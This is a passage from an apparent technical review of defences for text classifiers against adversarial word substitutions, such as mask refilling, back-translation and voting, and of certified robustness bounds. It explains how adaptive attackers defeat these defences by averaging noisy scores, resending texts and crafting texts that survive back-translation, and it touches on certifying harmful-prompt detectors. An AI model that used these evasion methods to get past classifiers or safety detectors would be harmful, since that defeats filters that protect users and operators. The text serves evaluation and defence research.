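| Random synonyms | 59.6% → 74.5% | 35.2% → 68.5% |
| Random adverbs inserted | 54.9% → 71.0% | 43.7% → 61.0% |
| One element refilled by a masked language model | 57.2% → 67.6% | 43.1% → 59.5% |
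| Back-translation | 76.6% → 36.0% | 54.1% → 8.5% |

Back-translation is the best defence in one test but useless in the other. Wang, Bao and colleagues attribute its failure to the translation system, a neural network that an attack can exploit. Another likely reason is that translation programs normally return the same output for the same input, so the attacker gets consistent scores and can search the defended system as easily as an undefended one.

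The other three defences did better in the test that gives the attacker more information. Random synonyms reached 74.5% against TextFooler because the standard search copes badly with random answers, not because the defence repairs text better when it is being queried. An attacker with access to the defended system could ignore its scores and send the texts prepared against the undefended classifier, which would reduce the result to 59.6%. The lower of the two results is therefore the better guide to what a defence can withstand, but it is still an upper limit, because a better attack may exist.

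LMAg, the gradient-guided version of mask refilling, is also random but doesn't follow this pattern. It helped far less when the attack ran against the defended model than it did on fixed adversarial examples.

### Repairing the text or confusing the search

A defended system can give the right label under attack because the rewriting repaired the text, or because the scores that guide the attack program were noisy or hidden and it failed to find a damaging text. After-attack accuracy counts both as successes, even though an attacker can often get past noisy or hidden scores with more queries or a different search.

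Suppose a word swap lowers the right label's average score by 0.05, but random rewriting makes each reported score vary with a standard deviation of about 0.10. An attacker who compares one score from before the swap with one from after it will see a fall only 64% of the time. Averaging five scores for each version raises this to 79%, and averaging 25 raises it to 96% but takes 25 times as many queries.

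A defence can greatly improve accuracy under attack just by confusing the attacker. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, introduced AdvFooler, which adds random noise to the classifier's internal vectors but leaves the attacker's substitutions in the text. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy after TextFooler from 11.9% to 49.1%, close to SAFER's 50.5% in the same tests. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, and the average number of queries rose from 439 to 2,759. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who repeated each query and averaged the results would get nearly the same word ranking as without the defence, but they did not test such an attacker.

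Averaging inside the defence can help the attacker in the same way. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* reports tests of a classifier trained on texts with random words masked and not refilled. With two words masked, attacks succeeded 77% of the time when the system classified a single masked copy, 91% when it averaged over five copies and 96% when it averaged over 50. If masking had mainly removed the attacker's words, averaging over more copies should have made the system more reliable at choosing the right label. The paper concludes that most of the apparent robustness came from obscuring the classifier's scores.

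Randomness in the defence doesn't always raise the result, because it also lets some attacks succeed by chance, as happened when Li, Song and Qiu used a single refilled copy of each text.

### What each voting rule reveals

MaskPure provides the clearest evidence of how much the attacker's view matters. Gietz and Kalita kept the masking and refilling the same and changed only how the system combined its 11 copies. They compared three voting rules:

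- Averaged scores: the system reports the mean score for each label.
- Vote shares: each copy votes for its top label, and the system reports the share of votes for each label.
- Bare winner: the system reports 1 for the label with the most votes and 0 for every other label.

In the worked example, the right label scores 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16 on five copies of a text, an average of 0.726. It wins on four of the five copies, so its vote share is 0.8 and its score under the bare-winner rule is 1.

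The next table adds three invented word swaps to the example, and each swap lowers the score of every copy. The masks stay fixed to keep the arithmetic simple, but the real system draws new ones for every query.

| Text | Right label's score in the five copies | Average | Vote share | Bare winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81, 0.16 | 0.726 | 0.8 | 1 |
| One swap | 0.80, 0.62, 0.90, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.624 | 0.8 | 1 |
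| Two swaps | 0.70, 0.45, 0.80, 0.58, 0.05 | 0.516 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Three swaps | 0.60, 0.30, 0.70, 0.46, 0.03 | 0.418 | 0.4 | 0 |

The same three swaps change the label under every rule, so the defence is equally easy to break under each. But an attacker who sees averaged scores can see progress after every swap, while one who sees vote shares sees none until the second swap, and one who sees only the winning label sees none until the label changes.

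TextFooler uses small changes in the model's confidence score both to rank words and to choose replacements. If the score is 1 in nearly every trial, all words look equally unimportant and all replacements equally ineffective. Li, Xu and colleagues note that an attack program skips a word when no replacement lowers the score.

The results on 1,000 AG News items match this account. Accuracy without an attack was between 95.6% and 96.3% under all three rules.

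| Attack | No defence | Averaged scores | Vote shares | Bare winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, K = 12 | 29.5% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 85.8% |
| TextFooler, K = 50 | 16.5% | 53.5% | 69.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 37.1% | 68.9% | 79.2% | 87.8% |

The defence picks the same label for a given set of copies whether it returns vote shares or only the winning label. The difference between the two, 9.5 points at K = 12 and 14.7 at K = 50, therefore can't come from better repair and must come almost entirely from what the attacker sees.

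The effect of K, the number of candidate substitutes for each word, supports the same conclusion. Raising K from 12 to 50 in TextFooler lowered accuracy by 10.4 points when the defence returned averaged scores, by 7.0 when it returned vote shares, and by only 1.8 when it returned just the winning label. The extra candidates help little in the last case because the attacker can't tell which ones do more damage.

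The effect of switching from averaged scores to vote shares is harder to interpret, because the two rules sometimes choose different labels. Voting limits the influence of any one copy, so an attacker can't change the label just by pushing a few copies to extreme scores. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that majority voting also made groups of image classifiers more robust than adding up their scores did. Some of the gain from voting may therefore be real. But Gietz and Kalita conclude that the field needs attacks designed for voting systems, since voting misleads the usual greedy search.

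Other defences show similar gaps. The next table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News after a TextFooler attack. RanMASK classifies copies of the text in which random words are masked but not refilled. RSMI, the method in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference*, uses gradients to choose which words to mask and adds noise inside the classifier.

| Defence | Averaged scores | Voting |
|---|---|---|
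| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| RSMI | 63.2% | 85.4% |

The gap between voting and averaging is largest for RanMASK with 5% of the words masked. With averaged scores it barely improved on undefended BERT, which scored 19.1% in the same tests, but with voting it reached 68.6%. Copies that differ in only a few words nearly always agree, so the vote is close to unanimous and the attacker learns almost nothing from it. With 90% of the words masked, the copies disagree more often and the attacker can learn more from the vote shares, which probably explains the smaller gap. Li, Xu and colleagues recommend using summed scores to show that a defence works, and the RSMI paper averages scores in its main tests for the same reason.

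### The lesson from image defences

Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem earlier. Most attacks on images use gradients, which show how to change each pixel to do the most harm. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradients were missing, random or misleading but the classifier was still open to attack. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

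Several of the broken defences worked in ways that resemble text rewriting. For defences that changed the image at random, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged the gradient over many random changes. For defences that cleaned the image with a step that had no usable gradient, they approximated the gradient by treating that step as if it left the image unchanged. Their attack reduced the accuracy of one such cleaning defence, used without adversarial training, to 0%.

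Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of a misleading test. One is that attacks with less access to the classifier work better than attacks with more. This sign appeared with text in the SST-2 tests, where random rewrites prepared without access to the defence did more damage than a search that could query it. They add that an attacker needs only one successful attack to break a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

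The comparison with images is limited because Athalye and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a full copy of the classifier, a condition the defences they tested were claimed to withstand. The operator of a text classifier can often keep it private and decide what the interface returns. The sender of a spam message, for example, may learn only whether it arrived. TextFooler can't run its normal search on that information alone, so withholding scores gives real protection and takes little effort.

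An operator can hide a classifier's scores without rewriting the input, so the fair comparison for MaskPure's 85.8% is an undefended classifier that also returns only a label. Gietz and Kalita instead compare it with 29.5%, which comes from an attack that saw full scores. The benefit of the rewriting itself against an attacker who sees only labels is therefore unknown.

Hiding the classifier's scores also doesn't stop every attack. Some attacks use only the label, and one reduced undefended BERT's accuracy to 58.3% in tests by Hoang and colleagues. The AdvFooler defence raised this to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise. An attacker can also search against a similar classifier that does show its scores, then send the finished texts to the real one. Tests on fixed examples model that attacker reasonably well, so they are worth keeping alongside harder tests.

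Random rewriting is also weaker when the attacker can try again. Suppose an attacked text gets the wrong label in 10% of random rewrites. A spammer who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one copy through. For this reason, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness where possible, and it reports that defences often work as well without it. An operator could make the random choices depend only on the text, so that identical messages always get identical rewrites, but a spammer could still change a comma and try again.

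### Attackers who plan for the rewrite

Wang, Bao and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker against a system that used a detector to flag texts and replaced words in them with random synonyms. To average out this randomness, the attacker made five randomly reworded versions of each trial text and used their average score. This lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points more than the ordinary attacks did. Making TextFooler adaptive in this way lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 60.1% on MR and from 89.2% to 87.3% on IMDB.

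The team concludes that averaging helps an attacker less with text than with images, because the attacker has a limited number of synonyms to try and can't follow a gradient. That may be right, but averaging five versions per trial still leaves a lot of noise. The attacker also did not try to evade the detector. As in the team's three-rewrite defence, texts that the detector accepts reach the classifier unchanged, so an attacker who concentrated on evading the detector could probably do much more damage.

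The special-marker attack did far more damage to RMLM than ordinary PWWS did, which shows how much targeting a specific weakness can help an attacker.

Bhandari and Chen showed that adversarial texts can still fool a classifier after back-translation. They adapted three attacks to find such texts in two review datasets, and the adapted attacks succeeded 60 to 75% as often as the originals. If an ordinary attack fooled the classifier on 80 of 100 reviews, the adapted one would fool it on 48 to 60, and back-translation through the chosen languages would correct none of those errors. In the fixed-example test, by contrast, 66% of attacked texts stopped fooling the classifier after back-translation through at least one language.

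Keeping the pivot language secret gives only partial protection, because much of the attack carries over to other languages. When Bhandari and Chen prepared texts to survive back-translation through two languages and then back-translated them through a third, 67 to 74% still fooled BERT, compared with about 51% of ordinary TextFooler texts.

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive test of back-translation or mask refilling against word substitutions in 2025 or 2026. The June 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* still describes the original mask-refilling defence by its results against TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, none of which adapts to the defence.

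The closest recent evidence is from *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which covers defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. When the attacker knew the defence, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are much larger than the margin of error. An attacker can adjust pixels more finely than words, so these results don't predict how far accuracy would fall with a text defence. They do show that simple input transformations still protect much less when the attacker knows about them.

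A new defence should be tested against an attack designed to break it. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of image cleaning by compression, criticises an earlier paper for testing an improved defence only against the attack that had broken the previous version. Testing each new text rewriter only against TextFooler has the same flaw.

### A checklist for testing a rewriting defence

- Measure clean accuracy with exactly the settings used under attack, including the masking rate, number of copies and voting rule.

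- State the query budget and report results for several budgets. Li, Xu and colleagues allow 50 queries per word, which is 2,200 for a 44-word news item. TextFooler used 317 on average against undefended BERT, so an attacker who wanted to average repeated scores could run that search only about seven times over. A low limit doesn't guarantee safety either, since the dictionary attack by Enhos and colleagues needed an average of only 27 queries against undefended sentiment classifiers.

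- Repeat every test that involves randomness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first fixing the random choices and checking that the attack works, then restoring the randomness gradually. If the attack fails even with fixed choices, the attack program is probably faulty. Each successful text should then go through the system again. In the RSMI tests, most texts that had fooled the system once received the right label on later runs. Hoang and colleagues ran each one five times and used the most common label, which is sensible for a sender who gets one attempt. For a sender who can keep trying, the tester should count how often at least one attempt succeeds.

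- Test with full scores and with labels only, and give the undefended classifier the same interface each time. This separates the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of hiding scores. Averaged scores should be among the results even if the final product will show only a label.

- Combine the attacks text by text. A text should count as protected only if the system labels it correctly under the fixed, in-the-loop and adaptive attacks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* uses this kind of worst-case count. It prevents a confused search from making the defence look stronger than it is.

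- Have people label the attacked texts without seeing the originals. Searches that have to get past a defence tend to change more words. In Bhandari and Chen's tests on Yelp reviews, TextFooler replaced an average of 41% of the words, and the version adapted to back-translation replaced 56%, so some of those reviews may no longer deserve their original label.

- Use enough texts. An accuracy of 82% measured on 100 texts has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. This applies to MaskPure's results on IMDB, where accuracy after TextFooler with K = 12 was 73% with averaged scores, 75% with vote shares and 82% with the bare winner. Those differences could be chance, although the same ranking on 1,000 AG News items is convincing. With 1,000 texts, the margin at 82% falls to about 2.4 points.

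## What can be proved about masking and refilling

A certificate is a proof, usually statistical, that no change of up to *d* words can alter the label of a particular text. It holds against every attacker, including an adaptive one, and for any replacement words, however long the attacker's candidate list. A test can only show that the attacks tried have failed. Random masking allows such proofs, with or without refilling, but only at masking rates well above the 20 to 30% that mask-refilling defences normally use.

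An operator can compute a certificate for a text as it arrives. If the certificate covers changes to three words and an attacker has changed at most three, the original text would have received the same label. That label may still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the label is stable. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) add in *CERT-ED* that a small change can alter a text's meaning, and the label should then change too. They also note that a certificate for word replacements does not hold if the attacker inserts a word.

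### Why masking makes a proof possible

In the review "the film is a refreshingly serious look at young women", the attacker changed "refreshingly" to "blithely" and "look" to "heed". If the masks happen to cover the fifth and seventh words, the original and attacked reviews become identical. A language model that fills the gaps from the visible words then has the same input in both cases, and so does the classifier, so the attack has no effect on that copy.

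This argument requires that neither the choice of positions nor the refills depend on the hidden words. Uniform random masking followed by refilling with BERT meets both conditions. LMAg does not, because it chooses positions using the classifier's gradients, which change when the words change. Mask-Defense does not either, because it compares each refill with the word it replaces. The argument also does not hold if a detector runs first, because some attacked texts then skip the masking.

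### The bound

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, used this observation to derive a bound for RanMASK, the defence that takes a vote over masked copies without refilling them. Gietz and Kalita extended the bound to MaskPure with almost the same proof. Suppose a text has *j* words, *k* of them stay visible in each copy, and the attacker has changed *d*.

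1. There are C(*j*, *k*) ways to choose the visible words, and C(*j* − *d*, *k*) of them avoid every changed word. The chance that at least one changed word stays visible is therefore Δ = 1 − C(*j* − *d*, *k*) / C(*j*, *k*).
2. Let *p* be the share of all possible copies of the original text that get label *c*. Copies in which the masks hide every changed word are identical for the attacked text, so they keep their labels.
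3. At worst, the attacked text loses label *c* on every other copy. Those copies contributed β × Δ to *p*, where β is the share of them that had label *c* before the attack.
4. The attacked text therefore gets label *c* on at least *p* − βΔ of its copies. If this is more than one half, *c* still wins the vote.

In the earlier example of a 40-word text with four changed words, Δ is 99.5% at a masking rate of 30%, so the bound proves nothing. At 90%, Δ falls to about 36%.

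### Why eleven copies are too few

There are too many possible copies to run them all, so the certifier draws a random sample and calculates a lower bound that *p* exceeds with 95% confidence. Both papers use the Clopper-Pearson method, which is exact for counts of this kind. If all *n* copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

When all of MaskPure's usual 11 copies agree, the lower bound is only 76%. If one disagrees, it drops to 64%. With the 5,000 copies that Zeng and colleagues use, 95% agreement gives a lower bound of 94.5%. A certificate therefore takes hundreds of times as much computation as an ordinary answer from MaskPure.

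The certificate also applies to the vote over all possible copies, which an 11-copy vote only approximates. If 51% of all copies still get the right label after an attack, the certificate holds, but an 11-copy vote between two labels will be wrong about 47% of the time.

### The trouble with β

Setting β to 1 is always safe, and the earlier proof for images that RanMASK builds on does so. A smaller β lets more texts pass. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by choosing random positions for the changed words and found that it was almost equal to *p* on average, so they set β to *p*. Gietz and Kalita do the same.

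An attacker does not choose positions at random, though. Suppose that one adjective largely decides a review's label and that the masking rate is 70%. Every copy that shows the adjective gets the right label, as do 70% of the copies that hide it, so *p* is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.79. With β set to *p*, the bound gives 0.79 − 0.79 × 0.3 = 0.553, which counts as a certificate. But suppose an attacker replaces the adjective with one that always produces the wrong label when visible. Then only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of copies get the right label, which is low enough to flip the vote.

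With β set to 1, the bound is 0.79 − 0.3 = 0.49, which is too low for a certificate, and this is the correct result. The published numbers for RanMASK and MaskPure are therefore good approximations for texts whose evidence is spread over many words, but they are not strict proofs. They are most likely to fail on short reviews.

### One changed word

The case of a single changed word shows how much masking a certificate needs. The chance that the mask hides the word is simply the masking rate *m*, so Δ is 1 − *m*. With β set to *p*, the condition becomes

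*p* − *p*(1 − *m*) = *p* × *m* > 0.5.

Since *p* can't exceed 1, *m* must be greater than 0.5. At *m* = 0.6, the classifier must give the right label on more than 83% of copies. The safe choice, β = 1, raises this threshold to 90% but leaves the minimum masking rate the same. No other choice of β can lower that minimum, because only copies in which the mask hides the changed word count toward the bound, and at a masking rate of 50% or less those copies can't form a majority.

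MaskPure's reported certificates conflict with this. On AG News, Gietz and Kalita report a median of one certified word at masking rates of 10, 30, 40 and 50%. The median here is the largest *d* that they can certify for at least half of the test items. The next table compares the published medians with the most that the bound could allow for a 44-word item, which is about the average length, if the classifier were right on every copy.

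| Masking rate | MaskPure, reported | RanMASK, reported | RanMASK, re-run by Huang and colleagues | Most the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 80% | – | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | – | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 95% | – | 5 | 4 | 12 |

At masking rates up to 80%, every number the two original papers report is one higher than the bound allows. The likely cause is a counting error in the procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe. The procedure starts at *d* = 0, raises *d* by one while the condition holds, and returns the first value that fails instead of the last one that passed, so a text with no certificate scores 1. The re-run by Huang and colleagues supports this explanation, since its medians are one lower at all three rates. Gietz and Kalita followed a similar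 procedure and probably inherited the error.

After this correction, MaskPure has a median certificate of one word at masking rates of 60 and 70%, and none at the 30% it uses in practice. No proof therefore supports its measured accuracy under attack. This doesn't mean the theorem is wrong or the defence is weak at 30%. The bound assumes that a copy gets the wrong label if even one changed word is visible, whereas refilled copies often get the right label with several of the attacker's words still in place.

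### What certified words cost in accuracy

RanMASK can certify against more word substitutions than MaskPure because Zeng and colleagues train its classifier on masked text and mask up to 95% of the words. On AG News, its clean accuracy was 96.2% with 40% of the words masked, 91.1% with 90% and 85.8% with 95%. The 90% rate is probably the best trade-off, with a corrected median certificate of four words. TextFooler typically changes about nine words in an AG News item, so a four-word certificate rules out only attacks that change fewer words than usual.

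Certificates for sentiment require a greater loss of accuracy. On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues report a median of two words, or one after the correction, at masking rates of 70% and 80%. Accuracy at those rates was 83.3% and 81.4% respectively, compared with 92.4% at a rate of 30%. At 90%, the classifier was no better than guessing. They explain that heavy masking usually hides the few words that carry the sentiment, and that this is less of a problem for news items because they contain many topic words.

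RanMASK does much better on long texts with plenty of evidence for the correct label. Huang and colleagues also tested it on emails averaging 228 words, which the classifier sorted into spam and legitimate mail. With 95% of the words masked, each copy of an average email kept only about 11 words. Accuracy was still 96.1%, compared with 98.0% without the defence, and the median certificate covered 11 words. On IMDB reviews of similar length, masking 90% of the words lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 86.9%, and the median certificate covered two words. Masking 95% lowered accuracy to 50%.

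Huang and colleagues delete random words instead of masking them, so their certificate covers insertions, deletions and replacements together. On the spam emails, when 90% of the words were deleted, the certificate covered a median of six edits and accuracy was 97.8%, which was no worse than RanMASK at the same rate.

### Refilling with a language model

Refilling could enlarge certificates by raising *p*, because a classifier trained on ordinary text handles complete sentences better than sentences full of masks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, with an earlier version of Ji and colleagues' method, in which Alpaca fills the gaps itself. They used 500 copies per text and the same bound.

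When an attacker could change 5% of the words, the share of texts both correctly labelled and certified was 11.5% higher on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News than with the masks left in place. These are presumably relative gains, since the test used only 100 texts per dataset and any difference in percentage points would be a whole number.

The AG News gain did not come from refilling. The best masking rate for changes of 5% was 80%, and Zhang and colleagues delete the masks instead of filling them at rates of 70% or more. They used refilling on AG News only when the allowed change was very small, such as 1%. That is less than half a word in an average item, so certifying robustness to it guarantees nothing about a real substitution.

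Certification therefore conflicts with refilling, because a certificate for even one word requires hiding more than half of the words, while refilling works best when most of them are visible. Both can work only when about 50% to 70% of the words are hidden. MaskPure's results in that range do not suggest that refilling helps. Its medians at 60% and 70% equal RanMASK's, and its accuracy is 1.4 to 1.7 points lower. The comparison is rough, because RanMASK used the stronger RoBERTa model and trained it on masked text. Diffusion language models might widen the range in which both can work.

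*CluCERT* avoids the language model's guesses by replacing masked words with synonyms from WordNet and word embeddings. Its bound multiplies Δ by γ, a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects how stable the replacements are. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so the basic argument no longer applies. If the masks hide every word, Δ is 0 and the bound allows no difference between the original and attacked texts, even though synonyms of "heed" may differ from synonyms of "look". The paper's certificates therefore need a further assumption about the attacker's words, and RanMASK was designed to avoid such assumptions.

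Chen and colleagues certify detectors of harmful prompts built from large language models. Each token is masked independently with probability *m*, and the bound is

score after the attack ≥ *p* − (1 − *m<sup>d</sup>*),

where *p* is the detector's average score on masked copies of the original prompt. This corresponds to the RanMASK bound with β set to 1. Depending on the model, the certificates covered an average of 1.00 to 2.00 changed tokens, at a masking rate of only 10%. Such a low rate is possible because the detector raises an alarm at a score of 0.000046 instead of one half. With the threshold at 0.1 or 0.5, the average fell to zero in a subset of the tests. Measuring scores that small took a million copies per prompt.

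### Why back-translation has no such certificate

A translation system works from the whole text, including every word the attacker changed, so no translated copy is certain to be the same for the original and attacked texts. Δ is therefore always 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. Two near-synonyms may well share a German translation, which would remove the attack, but this isn't guaranteed for words the defender hasn't checked. Adding pivot languages doesn't improve the bound, because each translation starts from the same attacked text.

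Sampling translations at random would give a distribution of outputs to vote over, as masking does, but a proof would need a limit on how far one changed word can shift that distribution. No such limit is known for neural translation systems, and a single word can change the translation of an entire sentence. A defender could also mask or delete most of the words and translate the rest. The masking bound would still hold, because it covers any later step that uses only the visible words. However, the guarantee would come entirely from the masking, and the translator would have only fragments to work from.
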